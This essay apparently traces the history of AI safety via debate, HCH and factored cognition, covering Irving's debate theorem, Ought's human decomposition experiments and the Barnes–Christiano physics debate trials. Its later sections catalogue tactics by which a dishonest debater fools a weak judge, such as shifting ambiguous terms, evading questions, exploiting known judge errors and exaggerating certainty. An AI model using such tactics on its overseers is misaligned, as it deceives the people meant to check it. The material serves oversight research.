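Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting primes. There are 31 primes below 128. Suppose Alice says there are 32. At each turn she must split the disputed range in two and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her total for the range, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it.

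| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 127 | 32 | 31 |
| 64 to 127 | 14 | 13 |
| 64 to 95 | 7 | 6 |
| 80 to 95 | 3 | 2 |
| 88 to 95 | 2 | 1 |
| 88 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 to 91 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge does seven additions and then checks whether 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one round.

In 1981, Ashok Chandra and colleagues had already used the mathematical idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time judge, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Irving and colleagues added the suggestion in 2018 that H could stand for a person and the provers for trained models. They called this an analogy, and did not expect any practical system to solve everything in PSPACE.

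### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the true counts, which no real computer could work out for large enough numbers. In 2020, researchers found that debaters with limited computing power can fail even when one of them is honest.

It also assumes optimal play, which training can only approximate. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near an equilibrium would not try to mislead, even if they sometimes missed arguments, but conceded that this was "far from a solid argument".

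The third assumption is that the judge is always right about the last small step. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate is right about every number except 91, which she believes is prime. She would be wrong about a random number less than 1% of the time. But Alice chooses where to put the extra prime, and Bob has to challenge the counts that include it because all her other counts are true. Alice can therefore end every debate on 91 and win. A low average error rate is little protection if a debater knows where the errors are.

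The judge must also accept some claims without checking them. When Alice says that there are 18 primes below 64, the judge accepts this because Bob has not objected. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski found this a strange way for a person to behave, since it requires the judge to assume that at least one debater is honest.

A less obvious condition of the theorem is that the judge can differ from problem to problem. For counting primes, the judge is a program that adds numbers and tests whether a number is prime. People can train and instruct a human judge, but they can't design her to fit the question. Irving and colleagues suggested that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity would limit debate. They left open whether people are above that threshold. Christiano's argument for HCH relied on a similar threshold for reasoners.

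Even granting all this, the theorem proves less than the honest-equilibrium claim. It guarantees that the correct answer wins, but not that both sides argue honestly. Suppose the correct answer is yes, Bob has to argue for no, and Alice has a strategy a* that always wins. If u is Alice's chance of winning, then u(a*, b) = 1 for every strategy b that Bob might use. Alice cannot improve on certain victory, and Bob cannot change the result, so a* forms an equilibrium with any strategy of Bob's, including one that consists entirely of lies. The 2018 rules let Bob agree with Alice instead, but whether he has reason to do so depends on how the judge chooses between two debaters who give the same answer. A later theorem, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), shows only that the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff.

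A dishonest Alice can also exploit randomness. If each step of a simulation includes random noise, she can choose noise that is plausible at every step but adds up to a very improbable result, and Bob then has no false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real debaters could learn to play that version and left the problem open.

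### One path through the tree

A debate can follow the same breakdown of a question that HCH would use. In the tree of 1,111 copies, each person above the bottom level asks ten sub-questions. In a debate about the top question, Alice states her answer and the ten sub-answers that support it. The judge checks that the answer follows from them, and Bob names the one he thinks is false. Alice then supports that sub-answer with ten more, and so on until they reach a claim that the judge can check directly. The debate passes through four nodes, one at each level, and in the tree of 1.1 billion copies it would pass through ten.

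Irving told the Future of Life Institute that a debate transcript is, in a sense, one path through amplification's tree. Checking one path can be enough because Bob is trying to find an error. If the top answer is wrong but follows from its sub-answers, at least one sub-answer must also be wrong. The same is true at every level below, so a Bob who can always recognise a wrong sub-answer will reach a mistake that the judge can see. If such a Bob finds no mistake, the whole tree must be right. The judge does far less work than the people in HCH, but the debaters must in effect know what the whole tree contains.

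The complexity class PSPACE has two equivalent definitions, one based on games of polynomial length and the other on recursion of polynomial depth. Debate matches the first and amplification the second, so Irving and colleagues expected the two methods to have similar capabilities in theory.

In practice, the methods differ in who breaks the question down. Irving gives the example of people judging a job application who would hate to be racist but never think to ask whether the applicant's name is affecting them. In amplification as first proposed, people write the sub-questions, so that question may never appear in the tree, whereas in debate an opponent can raise it.

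Debate can also be shallower than amplification. If a person can compare two holiday destinations at a time, finding the best of 1,000 takes an amplification tree about ten levels deep. A debate takes two turns, in which Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he names a better one. But Bob must be able to find the better one. Similarly, if Alice claims that there are no black swans and exactly one exists, Bob has to point to it. If he can't find it, he loses even though her claim is false.

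### Whether honesty depends on factored cognition

All of this assumes that the path leads to something the judge can check. If a question can't be broken into checkable steps, she has to guess at the end, and being right gives a debater no reliable advantage. For this reason, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats debate as closely related to factored cognition.

Rohin Shah, replying to Demski's essay, distinguished two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can either answer a question herself or find sub-questions whose answers she can combine correctly. In the weak version, some tree of sub-questions exists that she could verify step by step, but she may be unable to find it. Shah argued that HCH and amplification need the strong version, while debate needs only the weak one, plus debaters able to find the tree. (These versions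 are separate from weak and strong HCH.)

Irving and colleagues had already made the connection in different terms. In discussing whether honesty is the best policy, they worried about judgments that combine many lines of evidence, since a debate explores only one. Letting the opponent challenge any part of a summary works perfectly when the considerations add up, as the counts of primes do, but they were not sure that it works in general. They also worried about arguments that use concepts or methods of reasoning the judge doesn't have. They presented these problems as reasons why honesty might lose, and all of them are ways in which a question might lack steps the judge can check.

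A judge may not need to understand a step to check it. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, narrowed to one inference about "forgetful functors". Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. But Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. The judge then resembles the "human transistors" that Zhu worried about in HCH.

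Statistical questions also fit debate badly. Debaters would need about 33 rounds to settle the average height of everyone on Earth by repeatedly halving the population. Irving suggested changing the rules so that Alice states an average, someone picks a person at random, and Alice loses points according to the square of the difference between her number and that person's height. Her best move is then to state the true average at once. He was less sure what to do with a forecaster who has looked at years of weather data and simply feels that it will rain tomorrow. In Lakatos's terms, he was revising the protective belt, because he kept the idea that debate can settle such questions and looked for a better protocol.

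An honest debater could also admit that the debate is too short to settle the question. Suppose the question is who wins a game that may last longer than the 100 moves the debate allows. Alice says the debate can't settle it, and the two play on, with Bob trying to finish the game and Alice trying to delay. If the game is still going after 100 moves, she has shown that she was right. Honesty can win here without a full breakdown of the question, but only if there is a short proof that the debate can't settle it. Irving and colleagues gave an example of a game tree with no such proof.

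Demski tried to do without factored cognition. He assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show a person what is wrong with it, and that bad defeaters have defeaters too. For example, if an AI advises someone to spend $100 on a kitten, its opponent might object that the person's next flat may not allow pets. In Demski's version of the game, a debater gains a point for apparently defeating the previous argument, and the opponent loses two. Against an honest opponent, a debater who makes a false objection gains one point but loses two when the opponent exposes it, so honesty is an equilibrium. Demski later conceded that if debaters never run out of convincing dishonest replies, the judge can't tell this equilibrium from a dishonest one.

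Shah argued that Demski's assumption implied the weak version of the hypothesis, but later withdrew this claim. The honest-equilibrium claim can therefore hold without factored cognition, but it is then much weaker. Demski estimated that his argument supports reaching NP rather than PSPACE, because the judge must evaluate the first answer on its merits, and the later turns only stop her from being fooled. Debate was meant for questions whose answers she couldn't evaluate even with honest advisers, and for those the claim still needs the weak version. The weak version is the only form of the hypothesis that debate and amplification could share as a hard core.

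### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak for real debates, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. In the other version, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

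| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the committed version the judge had an apparently easier task, comparing two digits instead of choosing among ten, but the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any succeeded. Committing to a lie therefore seems to be a handicap, as the theory suggests, because the liar can no longer change the story to suit the pixels already revealed. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater also did better moving second, winning 68.4% of the time compared with 51.0% when moving first.

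Irving and colleagues reasoned that if the honest player wins, honesty is the optimal strategy. With six pixels, the dishonest player won on 11.1% of images, so honesty was not optimal on those images unless the search program that chose the pixels had missed a better move. In many of these cases, the dishonest player passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers blamed the rule against showing black pixels, which stopped the honest player from pointing to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

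The experiment could not test whether training makes debaters honest, because the researchers assigned the roles and used a search program with full access to the judge instead of trained debaters. It also did not involve factored cognition. A pixel can be misleading but not false, so neither debater had to break a disputed claim into smaller ones. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they saw more, whereas debate is meant for models that also reason better.

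An informal game with human players came closer. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who couldn't see it, and each could reveal one pixel. If the honest player said a certain spot was the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but would then have to explain why there was no green just above or below it. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, but left formal experiments to future work.

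## 2018 to 2020: the factored cognition hypothesis stated and tested on people

In 2018 Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, made its main project splitting hard questions into easier ones, which the pixel experiment had not required anyone to do. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question in a field of physics she has never heard of, and she will probably run out of time before she has learned enough. Suppose she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that she sees their answers at once. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, the tree has 10,101 people, who together do about 2,500 hours of work. Another level brings it to about a million people and 250,000 hours. Ought wanted to know which questions, if any, such a tree could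 not answer.

### Thinking in fifteen-minute pieces

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought set out the project in talks in April and May 2018. Developers usually train a system by rewarding its results, whatever reasoning produced them. Stuhlmüller wanted people to supervise the reasoning too, so that a bad outcome could arise only through a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. He thought this was a better starting point, though far from a guarantee of safety.

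In his scheme, each person receives a "workspace" containing one question. She can answer it, make notes, or ask sub-questions, each of which goes to somebody else in a new workspace. A budget limits how much help she can use. She has little time and doesn't see the rest of the tree of questions, so she can't build up an understanding that exists only in her head. Others learn what she has learned only if she writes it down. She can pass on a pointer to material that is too long to copy, for example to ask why a character in a novel crashed his car without pasting the novel into the question.

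One of Stuhlmüller's examples is a rough numerical estimate, which people build from upper and lower bounds on its parts. Suppose the question is how many dentists a city of a million people needs. Six people could answer it like this:

| Person | Question she sees | Whom she asks | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How many dentists does a city of a million people need? | B and C | 200 to 1,000 |
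| B | How many dental visits do a million people make in a year? | D | 1 to 2 million |
| C | How many visits can one dentist handle in a year? | E and F | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| D | How often does a person visit the dentist in a year? | nobody | 1 to 2 times |
| E | How many patients does a dentist see in a working day? | nobody | 10 to 20 |
| F | How many days a year does a dentist work? | nobody | 200 to 250 |

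For the lower bound, A divides the smallest number of visits by the largest capacity, and for the upper bound she divides the largest number of visits by the smallest capacity. F can do her part without knowing that anyone is asking about a city. But A had to think of dividing visits by capacity, which she could do because she already understood the problem.

Stuhlmüller later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in examples of this kind. A tree would need general methods for learning and forming new concepts to solve problems far beyond any of its members, and he expected those methods to be harder to get right. He worried most about an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader who reaches it has gained a feel for the subject by solving dozens of simpler problems. People who each have 15 minutes with a book they have never seen would have to replace that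 feel with written notes, and he wasn't sure how. He suggested that they start by working out the meaning of the relevant passages piece by piece and recording it in large linked structures.

He acknowledged that this resembled the symbolic AI of earlier decades, whose researchers tried and failed to write down the rules of reasoning. He thought his main advantage over them was that he could tolerate procedures that took an absurd amount of work, because a trained model would only have to approximate their results.

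As in Hubinger's proof about strong HCH, people in workspaces can carry out any algorithm. Stuhlmüller concluded from this that if the tree cannot solve a problem, it is because the people in it could not come up with the right program through short tasks, not because the tree could not run that program. Hubinger's proofs concern what a tree can run, so they leave open whether people can come up with the right program this way.

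### Existence, search and cost

Around the end of 2020, Rafael Harth, who had recently finished a master's degree and worked independently of Ought, tried to state the hypothesis precisely. He defined an explanation of a statement s as a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ together with one more:

"s₁, …, sₙ together imply s".

Anyone who rejects s must reject something on this list, even if only the claim that the others imply s. Each statement on the list can have its own explanation, which produces a tree. Harth also gave every statement a difficulty, d(s), which measures how hard it is for a particular person to check. The greatest difficulty that person can handle is c.

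The existence version of the factored cognition hypothesis is that, for every question, there is a tree for the correct answer in which each statement s at the bottom satisfies d(s) ≤ c. Shah had called this the weak version. In his newsletter summary of Harth's work, he noted that if this version is true and both sides play optimally, the correct answer is an equilibrium of an idealised debate.

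Harth illustrated it with a theorem in linear algebra, whose proof he split into seven claims. One of them is

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.

A judge who remembers no mathematics beyond school algebra can check this by multiplying out the bracket. If the opponent challenges this claim, the judge doesn't have to consider the other six, some of which use concepts she has never met. She can do this even though she could not have found the proof herself.

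The search version of the hypothesis is that HCH returns the correct answer to every question, which requires the people in it to find the explanations unaided. Harth described ideal debate as HCH plus an oracle that tells each person how to split her question. The oracle can make a large difference. Suppose a statement has 10,000 possible explanations, and only one is easy enough to check. A person who has time to look at 100 chosen at random has a 1% chance of finding it, while a debater who can search the whole list will always find it.

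The efficiency version adds that the tree must find good answers efficiently enough for amplification to compete with other training methods. Stuhlmüller included this among Ought's two main questions, which were whether factored cognition could match one person working over a long period on nearly all important tasks, and whether large enough trees could outdo every other systematic approach. If splitting up the work wastes too much effort, developers will have a strong incentive to train models in some less safe way.

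If people can find a tree with little effort, then they can find it, and if they can find it, it exists. The reverse isn't true in either case, so a debate researcher can give up the search version of the hypothesis without losing anything essential, while amplification needs all three versions. Harth concluded that talking about a single factored cognition hypothesis was a mistake.

### Harth's doubts about HCH

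Harth begins his case against the search version by asking readers to multiply 12 by 17 and write down each thought as it comes. Most people will probably write something like 10 × 17 = 170, then 2 × 17 = 34, then 204. They split the problem into smaller ones, so ordinary thinking already uses a kind of factored cognition. If a person who thought for a hundred years could solve a problem that an HCH tree could not, the reason can't be that only the tree splits problems up.

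He found the difference in how often a thinker can switch between asking questions and answering them. Each answer improves her understanding, and better understanding suggests better questions. He modelled this by supposing that every answer increases her progress by a fixed proportion k, so that after t questions it has grown to

(1 + k)ᵗ

times its starting value. She solves the problem when her progress reaches its difficulty.

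Say that a person at the top of an HCH tree has time for 50 sub-questions, and that each answer is worth 10%. She ends the hour with about 117 times the understanding she started with. Someone who works alone and spends a few seconds on each question might gain only a thousandth as much from it, or 0.01%. He overtakes her after about 48,000 questions and keeps going. She can't, and if the problem needs more understanding than her hour allows, she will fail even if every copy below her answers perfectly. (The figures here are invented, but the argument needs only a limit on her time.)

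She could ask a copy which sub-question to ask next. Harth doubted that this would help much, because finding the right question usually depends on what one has already understood, and the copy would have to build that understanding from nothing. He gave his own series of posts as an example. It began with bad sub-questions, and he discovered they were bad only by trying to answer them.

Harth added a problem of translation. If a subtree works for a thousand hours, the person who consulted it receives a piece of text without having done the thinking herself. She cannot absorb from that text a skill that takes hundreds of examples to learn. The people in the subtree may also discover something that matters more to the original problem than the question they were asked, and leave it out because they don't know what that problem is. He thought that the pointers and repeated conversations of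 strong HCH would ease the last difficulty but not the others.

He therefore predicted, with 85% confidence, that Ought would not show that people new to a subject, with at most 30 minutes each, could do anything equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before writing the series he would have said 50 to 60%. He was more hopeful about debate, where the debaters supply the decomposition, and gave it a roughly 60 to 80% chance of avoiding fundamental problems.

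Shah didn't accept the argument against HCH. Harth had excluded brute force, such as trying every possible decomposition, on the grounds that a good decomposition should make a problem simpler, but Shah saw no reason to. A tree in which everyone consults two others, continued for 99 levels, contains about 10³⁰ people. Perfect training would approximate it in 99 rounds of amplification, and Shah thought the number would be manageable even if real training took a hundred times as many. He didn't expect the reasoning of such a tree to resemble one person's at all.

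This reply is fair as far as capability goes, but if the tree succeeds by searching an enormous number of possibilities, its members are again close to being the "human transistors" that Zhu worried about.

### Programming in relay

Ought's researchers had begun looking for evidence well before this exchange. Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment in which programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it to someone new. Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on the amplification paper, had suggested the game. He wanted to know how much dividing work into short turns slows it down, and how the slowdown depends on the length of the turns. He thought ten-second turns would be hopeless and two-week turns much easier.

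The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and a working program. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player inherited a shared document of notes and a file of code, and the relay ended when someone found an answer the website accepted. The organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

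In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had more than five players, and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. Even at 90 minutes a problem, one person could solve 32 in that time.

That comparison exaggerates the cost of splitting up the work, because the players abandoned many chains early and most took part in only a few. The organisers made no controlled comparison and concluded only that relay was "probably" less efficient with inexperienced players. The way relay failed is more informative. The longest chain had 41 players and made good progress, but an early mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end, because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the program and find it. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. That player did best when an earlier player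 had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

This fits the hypothesis rather well, since players made progress on small tasks that needed little context and got stuck on others. But they had to create such tasks themselves, and mostly failed to. The relay also differed from HCH because the work passed along a single line and everyone could read the original problem. Goldhaber later said he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the poor results, and he drew no conclusion about factored cognition.

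### Judging film reviews one step at a time

By October 2019, Ought had switched from experiments in which participants broke down tasks to ones in which experts did the task and participants broke down the evaluation of the experts' work. More than 60 people were contributing over 150 hours a week. The switch made experiments easier to run. It also moved them from the search version of the hypothesis towards the existence version, because an expert who knew the material now supplied the decomposition.

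In Ought (2020), an expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that she thought was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. She then built the best case she could for the claim, true or not, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument. Some rated how likely a subclaim was given the quotations, and others rated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

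At least four judges rated every step, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed. They analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments in total. For comparison, some judges saw only the claim, and others saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims. Those who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
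|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time, and the method did better than that. It also rarely accepted a false claim, the error Ought most wanted to avoid. But the researchers had chosen the rule for accepting a step to suit the data, separately for each row. In the last row, the rule in effect required even the most sceptical judge to give every step at least 23%. When they instead required the 25th-percentile judgment to exceed 50%, the share of correct verdicts dropped to 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

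The last two rows differ by about two verdicts, so the study gave no real evidence that a deeper argument helps, and the hypothesis is about depth. If one layer of quotations works as well as subclaims supported by quotations, the experiment shows only that evidence helps people judge claims, which was already accepted.

The researchers also examined the mistakes. In one case, an expert defended the false claim that a film was about high-school activists by quoting Ebert's phrases "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Ebert was describing adults, but this was clear only from several remarks scattered through the review, such as one that a member of the group was a college graduate, and no short quotation could show it. In another case, judges accepted the claim that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread abroad. The subclaims established that the film was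 political and that he was glad it had spread, but left out that he was glad for artistic reasons. The opponent could only quote, and so could not point out the omission.

Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer's description of a film can make it obvious over a whole paragraph that he likes it, though no single sentence praises it. Ought examined 12 rejected true claims, attributed half of the rejections to ambiguous or indirect evidence of this sort, and recommended larger trees. For the false claims that got through, it suggested simpler steps, better-trained judges, and rebuttals that could include explanations. It had tried none of these remedies and didn't claim to know they would work.

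Larger trees would also give judges more chances to reject a true claim. The arguments with subclaims had 4.2 steps on average, and 42% of the true ones passed. If judges treat each step independently, they accepted a valid step about 81% of the time. In a tree where every claim rests on three others, five levels contain 121 steps, and at the same rate per step almost no true claim would pass. To keep accepting 42%, judges could reject at most about one valid step in 140. Extra depth helps only if it makes each step much easier to judge, or if the researchers stop requiring every step to pass. A debate avoids this problem because the judge checks only the step that the opponent singled out.

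Ought listed other weaknesses, including that its own employees wrote the claims and looked for ones that suited an argument of this depth. That choice should have favoured the method, which makes the mixed results more discouraging than they first appear. But Ought took the judges' wide disagreement as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough to them, which a better design might fix.

### Puzzles with the decomposition supplied

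In the experiments on algorithmic puzzles by Christiano and colleagues, a program written in advance generated the sub-questions, so nobody had to find a decomposition during the experiments. For distances in a network, one correct rule is that the distance from A to B is one more than the shortest distance to B from any neighbour of A. Whoever writes such a rule into the program has already found a decomposition, which most of the relay teams failed to do.

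The experiments tested whether a model can learn from its own combined answers. Christiano and colleagues compare their method to Expert Iteration, in which a game-playing program looks several moves ahead with the help of its current model, then trains the model to reach the same conclusions directly. In Expert Iteration, the result of the game provides an outside check. Amplification had none, so errors could have accumulated from round to round. The model nevertheless learned the puzzles, which is some evidence for the training half of Christiano's inductive argument. If it had failed, the natural conclusion would have been that the training was unstable. Neither result would have tested the factored cognition hypothesis, because these puzzles were already known to be decomposable.

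### What would have counted as refutation

In the existence version, every question has a suitable tree. Anyone can confirm a case by producing the tree, but refuting the claim would require showing that some question has no such tree, and a team's failure to find one doesn't show that. The search version is slightly easier to test because it concerns what people can find in a limited time, but it doesn't limit how many people take part. The cost version does, and results such as those of the relay count directly against it. The most ambitious version is therefore the easiest to refute, and researchers who retreat from it after a bad result end up defending a claim that experiments can hardly refute.

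Harth asked Shah whether the approach could still succeed if nobody ever demonstrated something like the textbook exercise. Shah said it could. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve such exercises without additional tricks, and he didn't think Ought did either. Its researchers had talked from early on about reaching larger trees by automating some of the decomposition or reusing earlier work. He thought Ought had chosen experiments whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than experiments whose failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work.

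The numbers support his argument. Working 150 hours a week in total, Ought's participants could complete 600 tasks of 15 minutes each. At that rate, the tree of 10,101 people from Ought's thought experiment would take four months to run once. A tree with one more level would take about 32 years, and even that would be tiny compared with the trees amplification is supposed to imitate. A failure with a few dozen people could easily come from the tree's small size, the software or the participants' inexperience.

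It was also sensible to look for a success. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a small team would solve the textbook exercise with probability 20% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. A success would raise her confidence to 95%, while a failure would lower it only to 45%. A small organisation with one experiment to run should prefer this to a test that is likely to fail ambiguously.

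But 45% is less than 50%. If success would be evidence for the hypothesis, failure must be some evidence against it, and ten independent failures would lower her estimate to about 11%. Ought's results were not independent, since the same awkward software or lack of practice could have spoiled several experiments. None of them was an attempt at the textbook exercise either. But someone who discounts each failure separately may never notice how many there have been.

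One success would not have settled much either. A critic observed that factoring already works well in many places, such as production lines and competitive markets. Amplification needs it to work in general, because a single sub-problem that people can't split up may spoil the whole answer. Solving the hardest exercise in a textbook by factoring would have been impressive, but it would not have shown whether factoring also works for AI safety research or military strategy.

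The researchers acted in line with Lakatos's negative heuristic. After the relay, Goldhaber considered the problems, the teams and the software as possible causes. After the film-review study, Ought proposed clearer claims, better instructions and bigger trees. Each response is plausible and leaves the hypothesis intact. These responses resemble the successive excuses Lakatos's Newtonian makes for a planet that strays from its predicted path. But Ought published the full data and described the hypothesis as an open question, so it was not quietly shielding the hypothesis.

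Lakatos allowed this sort of defence as long as it led to new predictions, and Ought's proposal for bigger trees did. Ought expected accuracy to improve with depth, and said that a tree of depth five should reliably settle a wider range of claims than one of depth two. It hoped that judges with no knowledge of a field could eventually check experts' arguments about whole collections of books. It did not say what it would conclude if depth five was no better than depth two.

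## 2020: false arguments that honest debaters cannot refute

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI began testing debate on people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, published early in 2020, describes their goal of finding rules under which judges reliably reach the right answer, no matter how hard the question or how devious the liar. Unlike Ought, they also said what would count as a negative result: a clear demonstration that debate cannot work for some class of questions, or at least a dishonest strategy that kept winning.

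They compared their task to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays her according to how good her answers look, she has little reason to be careful. Rules that get honest answers from her might also work on a model that knows more than its supervisors. If no rules work on her, training such a model is probably hard too.

Beth Barnes, who ran the experiments with Christiano, later told the podcast host Filan (2021) that debate is much easier to test with people than HCH is. Simulating a tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people, because none of them can be allowed to know what the others are doing, whereas a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

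### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. Two people who understood the puzzle debated it before a judge who knew little physics. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means available. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript.

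They chose the puzzles carefully. They dropped one about slinkies because videos showed what the spring does but none of their debaters could explain why. They did not expect debate to work when a debater can only report what happens.

At first the debaters exchanged free-form messages of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many paid online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had seen no debate, or only one side's explanation. The workers rushed, so the researchers recruited very able judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate. The results were still unreliable. This persuaded the researchers that the rules were at fault, and they gave up statistical comparisons to revise the rules faster.

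They later went back to online judges but screened them. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected attentive people who still needed help.

### How liars won, and the rules written against them

In theory, an honest debater can steer the debate to the flaw in a false argument. In the early debates, the liar could often avoid this by pretending not to understand a question, answering with another question, or repeating the most appealing part of their case. Liars also gained an advantage by choosing a misleading way to break the problem down and then making claims that were individually true, while the honest debater spent the debate attacking the liar's argument instead of presenting their own.

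After free argument failed, Barnes and colleagues introduced a fixed structure that required debaters to break claims down, which the 2018 rules had allowed but not required. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, using two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

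The new structure also exposed the weakness that a small piece of an argument is often ambiguous out of context. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air inside, a liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, which does displace more water once the air has gone, or the ice and air together, whose displacement doesn't change. The liar claimed to mean the ice alone when the opponent disputed the increase, and the ice and air together when the opponent disputed the spill. The honest debater could rarely explain this switch in 250 characters to someone already struggling with the idea of displacement.

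Cross-examination was the answer to this. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know what has been said since, and quote its answers to the judge. Before choosing what to attack, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. Either answer makes one part of the argument false, and if several copies answer differently, the judge can see the inconsistency.

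Nobody can copy a person, so the researchers devised substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could restart the debate from the point where the unclear phrase first appeared. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered the question.

Cross-examination also expanded the class of problems that debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. The halving method for checking a long computation works only if a debater can write down the computer's entire memory for the judge. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask copies of the debater about one symbol at a time, so the memory can be far too large to write down.

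But cross-examination may have undermined the claim it was meant to support. Barnes and colleagues thought that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, and if so, honesty can't be an equilibrium strategy. They compared the game to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another, teammates can't confer in secret, and a team loses if its members choose different moves. If a team follows a fixed plan, its opponents can predict and beat it. If its members choose at random, they disagree two times out of three. A liar under cross-examination is in a similar position, because its copies must agree with one another but remain unpredictable to the opponent.

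By December 2020 the list of rules had grown. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe several more tactics and difficulties, with a remedy for each.

| Difficulty | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can also argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| "True" is itself unclear for some statements | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
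| The liar keeps returning to the same question | A debater must give up some points to choose the next topic |
| The liar exaggerates certainty | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |
| The honest debater knows that one of two claims is false, but not which | Answers to later claims assume that the opponent's earlier answers are true |

To illustrate the rule about probabilities, suppose that statements of a certain kind are true 98% of the time. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. If each debater's score is instead the natural logarithm of that probability, then over 100 statements the liar gains about 2 points relative to the honest debater on the 98 true ones and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

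These changes all belong to the protective belt. The researchers kept the idea that two opposed debaters can lead a weak judge to the truth by narrowing their dispute, but changed how the narrowing works. Most of the rules deal only with the tactic that prompted them, so they count for little by Lakatos's standard. Cross-examination counts for more, because it was introduced to pin down vague wording but also led to a stronger theorem.

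### One wrong step in a thousand

While playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes met a problem that none of these rules solved. She believed that, without friction, both jets must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one jet would go further. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument contained a mistake, but she couldn't find it.

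Suppose Alice defends a false claim against Bob, an honest debater, with an argument of 1,000 steps. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither of them knows which. Bob knows from other evidence that the claim is false, but he has to point to the error to win. He can only guess, so his chance of winning is 1 in 1,000.

Following the argument down the tree doesn't help him, because each time he halves it, he has to guess which half contains the mistake. He reaches a single step after ten rounds, and the probability of ten correct guesses is 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could use the same method to find Alice's mistake in seven rounds because he knew the true counts.

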